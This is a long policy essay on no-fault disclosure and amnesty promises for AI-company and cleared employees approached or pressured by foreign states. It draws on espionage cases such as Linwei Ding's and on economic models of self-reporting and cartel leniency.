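# Amnesty and No-Fault Disclosure for Employees Approached or Pressured by Foreign States

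## What a no-fault disclosure promise covers

A no-fault disclosure promise protects people who report contact with a foreign state. An employer or government promises, within stated limits, that they will not lose their jobs or suffer some other named penalty because of the report or the facts in it. The contact may be a recruitment attempt, a threat, or an old connection that the person never mentioned. Employers and security agencies want to hear about such contact early, but the people who know about it often have reasons to keep quiet.

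On 3 June 2026 the security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint bulletin, which MI5 announced in Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). The text, available as the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters, pay for written reports and then ask for more privileged material. It directs people who think they are targets to their corporate security office. It also notes that some people who took the work have been prosecuted, lost their jobs or lost their security clearances. But it gives someone who has already written a paid report no assurance about what the security office would do if they came forward.

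AI companies have the same problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned staff that outsiders may try to use them to get company secrets, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. Those secrets include source code, unreleased models and model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The companies also employ many foreign nationals, some of whom have family a foreign state could reach.

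### Approach, pressure, prior contact and partial compliance

A person can need a disclosure promise without having spied in the ordinary sense of knowingly passing protected information to a foreign state.

An approach is an attempt by a foreign state, or someone acting for it, to win an employee's cooperation, whether openly or in disguise. The employee has done nothing and may not notice it. The Defense Security Service's *Elicitation & Recruitment*, a leaflet for American defense contractors, describes elicitation (drawing information out of someone in ordinary conversation) as hard to recognize and easy to deny. The open offer to work for a foreign government, known as the pitch, comes only after the intelligence officer has assessed and patiently cultivated the target, so an employee who waits for the pitch before reporting will report late.

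Pressure is a threat or demand that a foreign state directs at an employee, or at the employee's relatives, property or reputation. It may push the employee toward spying, but at this stage the employee is its victim.

Prior contact is a past link, unknown to the employer, with a foreign state body, such as a job, a grant, an acquaintance or a place in a talent program (a state scheme that pays researchers abroad for their expertise). The link may have been lawful and open at the time. The employee's fault, if any, is usually failing to disclose the link later, and that is a fault only if someone asked or a rule required disclosure.

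Partial compliance means doing some of what the foreign state asked before reporting the contact. It ranges from giving an answer that anyone could have found in a newspaper to handing over protected files, which is spying.

### How a secret becomes leverage

The main argument for forgiveness is that it makes employees harder to blackmail. Suppose an employee has taken money from a foreign client without telling their employer. If the employee would lose their job over it, the client can threaten to reveal the payment and demand something in return for silence. Giving in creates a second secret, usually worse than the first, which the client can use for the next threat. Sean Bigley, a lawyer who represented clearance holders for a decade, writes in ClearanceJobs that once blackmailers learn a target will give in, the demands tend to continue and grow.

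Once an employee reports a contact, the foreign state can no longer threaten to reveal it to the employer. That threat works only because the employee expects a penalty, so an employer that severely punishes every undisclosed contact supplies part of the foreign state's power over employees.

American clearance rules reflect much of this reasoning. *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), which sets out the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's criteria for clearances, treats concealment that leaves a person open to exploitation or duress as a possible ground for refusal in its own right. Steps to reduce that vulnerability are a mitigating condition, which the official deciding the case may, but need not, count in the person's favor.

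The argument that secrets expose employees to blackmail is appealing, and officials can stretch it a long way. For decades the US government treated gay employees as blackmail risks. In *Security Clearances* (1995), GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, examined eight revocations from before 1991 in which the employees believed their sexual orientation had played a part. It concluded that the agencies had apparently acted on concealment rather than on orientation itself, though in three of the cases the stated grounds were health, criminal behavior or relationships with foreign nationals. The Defense Department at that time required gay applicants to have told their relatives and coworkers, and could otherwise deny them a clearance as potentially open to coercion. GAO also found no clear link between sexual orientation and espionage. The existence of a secret is weak evidence that anyone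 has used it to blackmail an employee, or that the blackmail would succeed.

A Defense Department study, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, found that external coercion had played a diminishing role among Americans who spied, while divided loyalties had become more evident. Two thirds of those who had spied since 1990 had volunteered. A disclosure promise has little to offer someone who sought out a foreign service and wants to go on helping it. These figures are biased, however, because they cover only people who became known as spies and leave out employees who came under pressure, reported it and never passed anything.

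Even for the people it fits, a report removes only the leverage that depends on the employer's ignorance. A foreign officer can still threaten to tell a spouse about an affair or the police about a crime. The foreign state can also carry out a threat against a parent abroad whatever the employer knows, and might treat the report as a provocation. Under ODNI's clearance guidelines, one test of a foreign relationship is whether the person is likely to have to choose between a foreign individual's interests and those of the United States. An employee with a parent in danger may face that choice even after reporting candidly.

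The best security reason for limiting what a promise covers is that an employee's honesty about a threat is good evidence of character but does not remove the threat.

### What can be promised, and by whom

Protection has several parts because an employee deciding whether to report has several things to lose, and different bodies control them. In the table, "receiver" means the person or body to whom the employee reports.

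| What the employee wants to keep | Who can grant it | What limits the grant |
|---|---|---|
| The job | The employer | Later managers may take a harsher view |
| Access to the company's own systems | The employer | A continuing threat may justify withdrawing it |
| Access to classified information | The government agency that decides the clearance | The agency must resolve doubt in favor of national security |
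| Pay and promotion | The employer | Slow, informal penalties are hard to prove |
| Immigration status | The immigration authority | The employer can only sponsor an application or stop doing so |
| Confidentiality | The receiver, and everyone the receiver tells | Investigations and legal duties may require disclosure |
| Freedom from prosecution | The prosecutor | A private promise does not bind the state |

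A private company controls its employees' jobs, their pay and the use of its own systems. For an engineer without a security clearance, that covers a lot, since the company itself grants access to model weights and unreleased models. But a company could keep an employee who reports an approach or pressure on full pay and at the same grade, while moving them off the most sensitive project until it understands the threat. Managers may see the move as a precaution, but the engineer, whose career depends on being near the important work, may well see it as the punishment the company promised not to impose. A promise that does not mention access therefore leaves out something staff care about.

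The company has no say in whether an employee keeps a security clearance. The deciding agency makes the final decision, and the 2017 directive gives individuals no right they can enforce against the government. Officials must consider whether the person volunteered the information, and promptly reporting foreign contacts, requests or threats can count in the person's favor. They must also consider whether to suspend eligibility while they investigate, so even someone who did everything right can lose access for a time.

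An engineer on an employer-sponsored visa who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country, so a promise about the job matters more to that engineer than to a colleague who is a citizen. The company still cannot say how immigration officials would treat what they learned from the engineer's disclosure.

A generous-sounding promise can do the most harm when employees believe it protects them from prosecution. Bigley (2016), in *What Should Clearance Holders Self Report*, warned readers that anything they report about themselves can become an admission in a criminal case or a later clearance revocation, and suggested talking to a lawyer first when in doubt. If a security manager tells an employee "you will not be punished" and the employee takes that to rule out prosecution by the Justice Department, the employee has been misled, even if the manager meant well.

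### Four arrangements that are easily confused

An ordinary non-retaliation policy protects the act of reporting. Companies usually write such policies for reports about other people's misconduct, so the policies fit self-reports badly. A company could follow its policy exactly and still dismiss an engineer for an undeclared consultancy that the engineer's own report revealed.

No-fault disclosure protects employees from punishment for the facts they report, as well as for the act of reporting, within stated limits. How much protection it gives depends mostly on those limits. A rule that covers foreign contacts but not payments would not help an employee who had accepted a fee.

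Amnesty is forgiveness, granted in advance to a class of people, for conduct that could otherwise bring punishment. Nextgov's *Why plugging leaks sometimes means protecting leakers* (2024) outlines a proposal for a federal amnesty statute. Employees who report a suspicious email or contact would get full amnesty, at least the first time, with protection for their clearance, access and performance rating. Those who unwittingly helped to release protected information and then reported it would also be protected. For people who released information deliberately because someone had threatened them or a relative, officials would consider amnesty, particularly if the report had intelligence value. Dismissal and prosecution would remain for extreme cases. The proposal leaves open how many times an agency should forgive the same person, and it would have agencies decide case by case. That discretion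 lets an agency respond to real danger, but a frightened employee could not know the outcome before reporting.

Leniency means reducing or waiving a penalty for someone who comes forward and cooperates. The psychiatrist David Charney has proposed it for actual spies. Under the plan in NOIR4USA's *Rationales for the NOIR Concept*, spies who turned themselves in would avoid prison but accept other serious punishments and help the government work out what it had lost. Spies who were caught would face penalties at least as harsh as today's, because fear of capture would make surrender attractive. The plan's defenders concede that it might weaken deterrence somewhat, but argue that ending the spying sooner matters more. An employee who has received one odd message doesn't need leniency, and might be alarmed to find that the same policy covers spies.

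A no-fault rule that covers conduct deserving punishment works as an amnesty for that conduct, so the arguments about deterrence apply to it too.

### An invented case

A hypothetical engineer at an American AI company works on an unreleased model and has a parent who still lives in the country where the engineer grew up. A consultancy with a plausible website offers a fee for short written opinions on the AI industry, and the engineer accepts without telling their employer. The client asks one question about published research and one about the job market, and the engineer answers both from public sources. The fee comes from the account of somebody the engineer has never met. The client then asks about the unreleased model. When the engineer puts off answering, the client suggests moving to an encrypted app, where he says he hopes the engineer's parent is keeping well.

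Apart from the last remark, the story follows the Five Eyes bulletin closely. It also matches NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), a notice from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center about recruiters who begin with innocuous topics and go on to demand non-public information. The engineer could report at four points:

1. At the offer. The engineer has nothing to admit, and little reason to suspect anything. NCSC advises federal employees to get permission for all outside work in advance. A rule of that kind would bring the offer to a security officer without requiring the engineer to recognize a spy.
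2. After the two answers. The engineer must now admit to undeclared paid work and, if the client acts for a foreign state, to partial compliance in its mildest form. No company secret has gone, although the Five Eyes agencies warn that even unclassified information can help to complete a picture when an intelligence service combines it with other material.
3. At the question about the unreleased model. The client's purpose is much clearer, and the company can warn other staff. The admission is the same as before, with some delay to explain.
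4. At the mention of the parent. The engineer is under pressure. A report would still end the hold that the hidden consultancy gives the client, but the parent would be no safer.

As the engineer sees more reason to report, reporting also becomes riskier. If the engineer reports when the offer arrives, a non-retaliation policy would be enough. After giving the two answers, the engineer needs a no-fault rule that covers undeclared work and the fee. Once the client has mentioned the parent, the engineer also needs to know what will happen to their access and whether anyone can help the family. If the engineer answers the question about the model before reporting, the prosecutor's view may matter more than the company's.

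An engineer with a clearance would be legally required to report attempted elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement aimed at protected information, according to ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the federal reporting rules. The briefing adds that prompt reports bring support before matters escalate. *What is Self-Reporting?*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles most clearance investigations, says that reporting a problem is preferable to having it discovered. A legal duty alone may not get people to report. ClearanceJobs' *Sextortion and Your Security Clearance* (2018) says that most people exposed to blackmail do not report it, but this is an impression from legal practice, and people who stay silent are hard to count.

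### Evidence on whether such promises work

Employees' failure to report foreign approaches is hard to observe, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of sources. Company policies and training materials show what staff have been told, though not what they believe. Economic models of the choice between reporting and hiding identify when forgiveness brings people forward and when it encourages the offense. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single rule, but they usually involve small sums of money and no foreign government.

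Tax amnesties, cartel leniency and similar government programs involve real penalties, but their records cover the people who came forward much better than those who did not. Aviation and health care have long experience of non-punitive reporting, though mostly of honest mistakes that no adversary was trying to exploit. Clearance decisions are closest to the engineer's situation and show how officials weigh a late or partial confession, but the published ones come mainly from disputed cases, so they contain little about reports resolved without dispute. The investigations of scientists over foreign affiliations are evidence of what a researcher with ties abroad has learned to expect from disclosure. Employment law determines what the engineer could do if the company made a promise, received the report and then changed its mind.

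## What AI companies tell staff about foreign approaches

In 2026 a woman struck up a conversation with an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She told him she came from a small California town near where he had grown up and that she liked climbing, as he did. He turned down an invitation to dinner but met her again the next day near his hotel. He later said that something "felt off." He reported her to Google's security team, which told him she was most likely a spy.

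The engineer gave this account anonymously to reporters for the New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2026). A second person confirmed it to the paper, which makes it good evidence that the meeting and the report took place. The details above come from two summaries of that article, the Indian news agency IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) and a piece on the Italian technology site Key4biz. Neither summary explains how the security team reached its conclusion about the woman, so the evidence about her is weaker.

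The engineer was also in an easy position to report. Neither summary mentions a payment, a leaked secret or a broken rule, so he had apparently done nothing that Google would need to forgive. An engineer who had gone to the dinner, started a relationship and talked about work before growing suspicious would have risked much more by reporting, so the gym story is a poor guide to what that person would do. The summaries also don't mention whether the engineer's projects or access changed after he reported.

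Google did tell him what it had concluded. This matters because an employee who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the report was useful or whether it led the company to investigate them.

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get information, had nearly doubled in a year. Key4biz reports that many of the attempts targeted staff in the AI division. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, without underlying figures, and Google warned its staff about such approaches that same year. If the warning made employees more likely to report suspicious strangers, the count could have risen even if the number of actual attempts had not.

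Federal figures show that reports of suspicious contacts can fall while identified incidents rise, so the number of reports can be a misleading measure of the threat. DCSA identified roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology from cleared defense contractors and universities, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, IANS notes, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to a little over 22,000.

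### What the training covers

Of the three companies' training programs, OpenAI's is the best described, mainly because people familiar with it talked to the Wall Street Journal for the October 2026 story in Mint. In one scenario, an OpenAI employee takes their child to a San Francisco playground and keeps meeting a stranger who also has a child. The stranger makes small talk, asks about the employee's work, and turns out to be a spy. Company leaders have also told staff that outsiders might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. OpenAI illustrates seduction with a story about an American diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blond woman to his hotel room with Champagne. When he declined, they sent a red-haired woman and then a young man.

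The rest of the advice covers everyday precautions. Staff should not wear the OpenAI logo outside the office, should use laptop privacy screens on public transit, and should wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Slack messages repeat the advice. On the record, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal only that the company has a security team with experience in areas including insider risk.

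Less is known about Anthropic and Google. The Journal, again without naming its sources, reported that their employees had received similar warnings. According to the Times, all three companies issued advice in 2026 that ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars.

This advice may prevent some approaches, but it also gives employees new things to hide. Suppose an engineer at a conference drinks alone in the hotel bar and chats about work with a friendly stranger. To report the stranger, the engineer must admit ignoring the advice. The company badly wants the report and has almost no reason to punish the engineer for the drink, so a no-fault rule could cover such a lapse with very little harm to security.

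Some companies have also discussed no longer sending single male employees to conferences abroad. If reports of honey traps lead to restrictions like that, a single man who reports an approach may be helping to stop himself and his colleagues from travelling. This could discourage reporting, even though the company would not mean the restrictions as a punishment.

This worry is greater for foreign nationals. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies a national security vulnerability, and have alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. A Chinese engineer who reports pressure from a Chinese official might reasonably fear that the report will count as evidence for that view.

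The scenarios journalists have described involve curiosity, money and sex, but not threats to an employee or a relative abroad. Yet the industry has already had an alleged case of intimidation. In October 2026 American authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company. According to Key4biz, investigators believe the Russian government instructed him to do this to frighten Palantir's staff because of the company's support for Ukraine. An employee in that position has nothing to confess, but needs to know whether the company will help and whether it will start to see them as a risk.

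Neither the Journal's story nor the two summaries of the Times article mentions any promise to protect staff who report an approach. This is weak evidence that the companies have made no such promise, because the journalists were writing about spies, and any of the three companies could have a written no-fault rule that nobody mentioned to them. Even then, the rule would encourage only the staff who had heard of it to report.

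### Who would receive the report

An employee deciding whether to trust a promise will also consider who would hear the disclosure, and that person is increasingly likely to have worked in intelligence or law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that relied in part on a person familiar with each company's plans. The investigation found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's global head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, joined in August 2025 after nearly 24 years at the FBI.

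People with this background should be better than a human resources department at judging whether a stranger in a gym is a spy. But they may also make a nervous employee feel like a suspect, especially if the same team receives reports and monitors staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Those measures protect model weights, but an employee with an undeclared consultancy could see them as reasons to keep quiet.

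A security team may also want to move the employee off sensitive work to protect them. Mark Trott, who spent more than a decade in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office, said that a person who loses access to anything a foreign service wants is no longer a target. He is quoted in World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, a Chinese-language summary of a San Francisco Standard article. If he is right, reassignment might protect an engineer under pressure better than anything else the company can do, but it would also take away the work the engineer was afraid of losing.

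Anthropic made the firmest statement of any of these companies in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock market listing in November 2026. It disclosed that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted the company and probably would again. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, as Constantin reports. Companies word such filings carefully, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic considers a risk than anonymous descriptions of a training session. But the disclosure was written for investors, and the warning, as reported, does not cover what would happen after an employee disclosed such pressure.

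### Linwei Ding

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had not reported himself. The verdict is the strongest evidence available for any such case at an AI company. When prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) described spies and employees who steal as a new problem for companies that were hiring quickly.

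According to the trial evidence summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google engineer found guilty economic espionage and theft confidential AI technology*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

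According to the indictment, as reported in the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24's *Інженер Google викрав комерційні таємниці компанії про ШІ, щоб передати їх Китаю*, Ding pasted the contents of Google files into a notes application on his laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which kept Google's data-loss systems from detecting the transfer. Google later grew suspicious and began to question him about the uploads, and he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

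Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, more than six months after the last upload. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). Prosecutors say he had not told Google about either of his Chinese affiliations. Company officials also reviewed surveillance footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at his building, which made it look as though he was there while he was in China. A Google spokesperson said the company investigated and quickly referred the case to law enforcement.

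A no-fault rule for undeclared outside work probably would not have led Ding to come forward. According to prosecutors, the uploads began about a month before the talks over the Chinese job, so there was little or no time when he had only an undisclosed affiliation to admit. The Justice Department's summary also doesn't describe anyone threatening him. He was seeking investors by talking about copying Google's technology, and an offer of forgiveness gives someone who expects to profit from an offense little reason to disclose it.

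An amnesty would more likely have helped the colleague who scanned Ding's badge. Fortune doesn't report what that person knew, and scanning a friend's badge can look like a small favor. But if the colleague later became suspicious, reporting Ding would have meant admitting to a part in the deception. If Google had promised to overlook such minor help, it might have learned about the trips to China sooner. This is speculation about one person's motives, but foreign services and dishonest employees often need small favors from people who don't know the purpose, and those people are usually easier to forgive.

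Ding's case also supports a cutoff. By the time Google asked about the uploads, it already had a lead. If a promise still protected employees at that stage, they could stay silent until they were questioned and then confess.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, is much less settled. Fortune reported his arrest on 13 October 2026. According to IANS, prosecutors say that he covered a recorder in toilet paper and hid it behind the TV in a meeting room that executives used. They have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character."

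Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and his lawyer wrote in a court filing that they had acknowledged finding no new evidence of either. Prosecutors say that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer, and that what he intended to do with them "remains under investigation." According to Key4biz, the files include recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, one of them with representatives of a foreign government.

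In late November a court released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and IANS reported on 2 December that the judge would hear the request the next day.

The Journal, IANS and Key4biz do not explain how the device was found or mention any report by Alfozan himself. The case therefore provides very little evidence about disclosure promises, since nobody has established that there was a foreign approach to disclose. It may still affect what his colleagues expect. The charge is a recording offense, but when FBI Director Kash Patel announced the arrest, he called the protection of AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. An employee with an awkward foreign contact could easily conclude that the authorities will assume the worst.

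### The cases that stay private

Former counterintelligence officials agree that the public sees only a fraction of what happens. Holden Triplett, who led the FBI's offices in Russia and China, said that spies usually go uncaught and that companies do not publicize the ones they catch, according to World Journal. Austin Berglas, who ran the FBI's cyber branch in New York, told the Times that the known incidents were only a small part of the problem. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) cites former FBI officials who say that technology companies and the government have sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage cases for fear of hurting business. These sources are mostly named and have relevant experience, though Triplett now runs a security consultancy and has a commercial interest in the threat.

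Companies that keep embarrassing cases quiet probably also don't publicize cases in which an employee came forward and was treated well. An engineer who took a fee from a fake consultancy, told the security team and kept the job would not want publicity, and neither would the employer. The lack of public examples therefore does not show that companies treat such people badly, but staff mostly see cases that ended in arrest and have to guess how their own employer would respond.

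ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* quotes US Attorney Craig Missakian as saying after Ding's conviction that the jury had sent a message that such theft "will not go unpunished." That is a sensible message for people considering stealing trade secrets, but an engineer who has answered two harmless questions for money may hear it and decide to say nothing. To show that engineer what happens to people who report, a company could tell staff each year, without naming anyone, how many people reported a foreign contact and how many of them kept their jobs and their access.

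## Economic theory of when forgiveness brings people forward

An engineer who was paid for two harmless answers and now distrusts the client has to decide whether telling the employer is riskier than keeping quiet. Economists treat this as a comparison of the expected losses from each choice. The comparison leaves out shame and loyalty, but it shows what a promise of amnesty can and cannot change.

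### The decision to report

If the engineer keeps quiet, the employer may still discover the contact, with probability p, and the engineer then suffers a loss, F. The engineer also remains under pressure from the foreign state, which is a further loss, S. The expected loss from silence is pF + S.

If the engineer reports, the employer may or may not keep its promise. Call the engineer's belief that it will c, and the loss if it does not R. The foreign state may also take revenge for the report, and T is the expected cost of that reprisal. An engineer who weighs only these things reports when

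(1 − c)R + T < pF + S

Suppose discovery would cost the engineer 100, and reporting would cost them 80 if the employer broke its promise. The second figure is lower because even an employer that breaks its word may be a little kinder to someone who came forward. This first case leaves out pressure and reprisals. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of 10, so the engineer reports only if they think the promise is more than 87.5% likely to be kept. The table adds higher chances of discovery and a reprisal with an expected cost of 10.

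| Chance of discovery | Belief needed, no reprisal | Belief needed, expected reprisal of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 87.5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 30% | More than 62.5% | More than 75% |
| 50% | More than 37.5% | More than 50% |

Detection and forgiveness therefore support each other. With these numbers, every ten-point rise in the chance of discovery lowers the belief the engineer needs by 12.5 points. Reports also improve detection, since one engineer who names a fake consultancy lets the security team look for colleagues who dealt with it. But the engineer acts on the perceived chance of discovery, so monitoring nobody knows about brings no one forward. Monitoring can also do harm if it makes staff trust the security team less.

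Harsher punishment for concealment encourages reporting only if people who come forward can expect better treatment than those who are caught, even when the employer breaks its promise. If the employer would treat both groups the same after breaking its promise, R equals F. Without pressure or reprisals, the condition then becomes c > 1 − p, which does not depend on the size of the penalty.

Reprisals are harder for the employer to address. Its promise affects only the term (1 − c)R, which cannot fall below zero, so once T is at least as large as pF + S, no assurance about the engineer's job is enough to make reporting worthwhile. The employer would have to reduce the reprisal itself, for instance by hiding the report from the foreign state or helping a relative to move. It could also pay people who report, but money would not protect a parent abroad and might tempt staff to invent approaches.

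The foreign officer influences several of these numbers. Pressure makes silence worse for the engineer, so an officer who understands the engineer's position will stay friendly while the engineer cooperates and will threaten harm only if the engineer talks. The officer can also threaten to expose an engineer who refuses the next demand. If the engineer then refuses and says nothing to the employer, discovery is almost certain and the expected loss is close to 100. Giving in may keep the chance of discovery at 10%, for an expected loss of 10 plus the harm from continued pressure. If the engineer sees only a 50% chance that the employer will keep its promise, reporting has an expected loss of 40, so giving in looks better unless the continued pressure adds more than 30.

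### What a discount for self-reporting can do

The standard economic argument for rewarding confession comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In its basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act by comparing its benefit to them with the penalty they expect. The authority examines some of them at random, and those it finds guilty pay the full penalty, s. People who report themselves pay a smaller penalty, r, and avoid examination. If the chance of examination is p, offenders report when r is no more than p × s.

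If the full penalty is 100 and the chance of examination is 10%, the expected penalty for hiding is 10. The authority can therefore set the penalty for people who report at 10 or slightly less. The expected penalty for committing the act is then about the same as before, so about the same number of people do it, but now they all report. The authority saves the cost of examining them, and cautious people are better off because they face a small, certain penalty instead of risking a large one.

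This argument supports a reduced penalty for people who report, rather than a full amnesty. Under a full amnesty, anyone willing to confess could commit the act without penalty. For undeclared paid work, a suitable penalty might be handing over the fee and accepting a written warning. The reduction should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses when the police know little, and a small one once the police have a strong case. This is another reason to end an employer's offer once questioning begins.

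They suggest that employers could use the same approach for staff who admit to drug use or petty theft. But people in the model know exactly what penalty they will face if they report, whereas an engineer who is 90% sure the employer will keep its promise is still taking a risk, so much of the benefit to cautious people disappears.

Kaplow and Shavell offer several reasons why people stay silent. The discount may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught, or may not realize what they have done. Others may have good reason to think nobody will find out. A company can improve its promise of leniency and train staff to recognize approaches, but neither is likely to persuade an engineer who met a recruiter only in person, on holiday, and knows the company has almost no way to find out.

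### Lessons from cartels

Competition authorities offer leniency to cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide markets. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, model an authority that commits in advance to its fines, discounts and how it divides its staff between opening inquiries and proving cases. Companies then repeatedly decide whether to collude and whether to confess.

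In this model, leniency lowers the expected fine for collusion, so some cartels form that full fines would have prevented. But it also ends cartels sooner and frees investigators for other cases. An authority with enough resources to prevent collusion through full fines should not offer leniency. One with limited resources should, and it should waive the whole fine. But if resources are so scarce that the authority can rarely prove a case without a confession, companies keep quiet and leniency achieves nothing. The same could happen at an AI company that has little chance of finding hidden contacts.

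The model also suggests that people need a reason to change their minds. Suppose a cartel faces a 20% chance of an inquiry, a 50% chance that the inquiry succeeds, and a fine of 100. Its expected fine is 10 before an inquiry opens and 50 afterwards. A company that was willing to collude at 10 may confess at 50. If leniency is available only before an inquiry, no company in the model confesses, because nothing has changed since it chose to collude.

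In his survey of this research, *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo traces that finding to the simplifying assumption that a company can no longer be punished for having belonged to a cartel once it breaks with it. In later models without that assumption, a company can break with the cartel and report it to escape the fine, even before an inquiry begins. Motta and Polo also accept that early confessions could make sense if fines grow with time or the perceived risk changes.

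A deceived engineer may be prompted to come forward when the client asks about the unreleased model, but one who has knowingly hidden a foreign grant for years may need a prompt from the employer. For example, a company could circulate the name of a fake consultancy, announce that it will check for payments, and give staff it has not yet questioned a month to come forward.

Reporting can also mean giving up future income. Motta and Polo find that a company needs a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies, because confessing ends its cartel profits. Similarly, an engineer who enjoys a steady consulting fee would need a larger discount than one who wants to escape the client.

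### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a cartel member, an employee whose parent is threatened by a foreign officer did not choose to offend, and punishing the employee cannot deter the officer. The usual objection to leniency, that it encourages people to offend, therefore barely applies to forgiving someone for having been approached or threatened. It applies more to choices the employee still controls, such as taking an undeclared fee or answering a question about protected work.

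Cartel leniency also exploits distrust among offenders. Each company holds evidence against the others and knows that another could report first. In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2004) finds that paying the first reporter out of the other members' fines could in theory prevent cartels altogether, if the fines were high enough. Even without a reward, leniency can discourage companies from joining a cartel because it makes their partners harder to trust.

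An engineer and a foreign officer are not racing to report first, because the officer may be abroad and has no reason to confess to an American employer. Such a race is more plausible among colleagues, such as Ding and the employee who scanned his badge, but a promise limited to whoever reports first would be cruel to an employee under threat who hesitated for a day.

Spagnolo also finds that leniency can protect a company from retaliation by its cartel partners. The partners punish a defector by competing harder, but reporting the cartel can limit how severe a punishment they can credibly threaten. An employer has no comparable way to stop a foreign police force from pressuring an engineer's parent.

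A company that confesses to price-fixing may still face prosecution for bribing the official who awarded the contract. Spagnolo and Luz argue in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing* that immunity from the competition authority alone may then be too little to bring anyone forward. For an engineer, the risk of prosecution or of losing a visa likewise counts against reporting, whatever the employer promises about the job.

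Spagnolo argues that cartels suit this kind of analysis because the offenders are trained managers who calculate what they stand to gain and lose. A frightened engineer may not make that calculation, and the inequality is better for showing whether a policy makes people more or less likely to report than for predicting how many will. Researchers have tested some of its logic on human subjects.

### Why a company may break its promise

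Before an engineer reports, the company has good reason to want the engineer to believe its promise, because the report could expose a fake consultancy and protect other staff. Once the company has the information, it no longer needs the promise to get it. Its cheapest protection against an employee who has dealt with a foreign client is then usually to cut that employee's access.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A promise worth making beforehand becomes worth breaking once the other side has acted on it. The managers who made the promise may have meant it, and the manager who cuts an employee's access after a disclosure may be responding sensibly to the risk as it now appears. But a colleague who hid the same contact keeps their access, so the company has left the honest employee worse off.

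Staff can foresee this. If they expect the company to cut their access after a report, they do not report, and the company loses the warning it wanted. Both sides would be better off if the company could bind itself in advance not to cut access. Staff may also remember times when government agencies broke similar promises.

Written rules help if they make it harder for managers to change their minds. According to Spagnolo, few companies applied under the first American leniency policy for cartels, which began in 1978 and left prosecutors wide discretion. The 1993 version made full amnesty automatic for the first company to report before an investigation. Spagnolo argues that uncertainty and discretion greatly discourage self-reporting. But an employer cannot promise to ignore every future danger, so it needs some discretion over access.

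One solution is to promise less. Suppose a company says it may briefly move a reporter to other work, a loss of 5 to the engineer, but will protect their job and pay. If the engineer is 95% confident in this promise and would lose another 60 if it were broken, reporting has an expected loss of 8. Silence has an expected loss of 10 at a 10% chance of discovery, so the engineer reports. Now suppose the company makes a sweeping promise to change nothing. If the engineer is 80% confident in it and would lose 80 if it were broken, reporting has an expected loss of 16, and the engineer stays silent.

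### When reputation keeps the promise

Cartel members cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they rely on the profits they expect from continuing to deal with one another. An employer that wants more reports in the future has a similar reason to keep a promise that no court would enforce.

Suppose breaking one promise would save the company G, mainly by avoiding the risk of leaving the reporter's access in place. Future reports are worth V a year, and staff stop reporting altogether if they learn of the betrayal. Let q be the chance that they learn of it, and δ the value the company puts today on a benefit of 1 next year. Keeping the promise pays when

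G < qVδ/(1 − δ)

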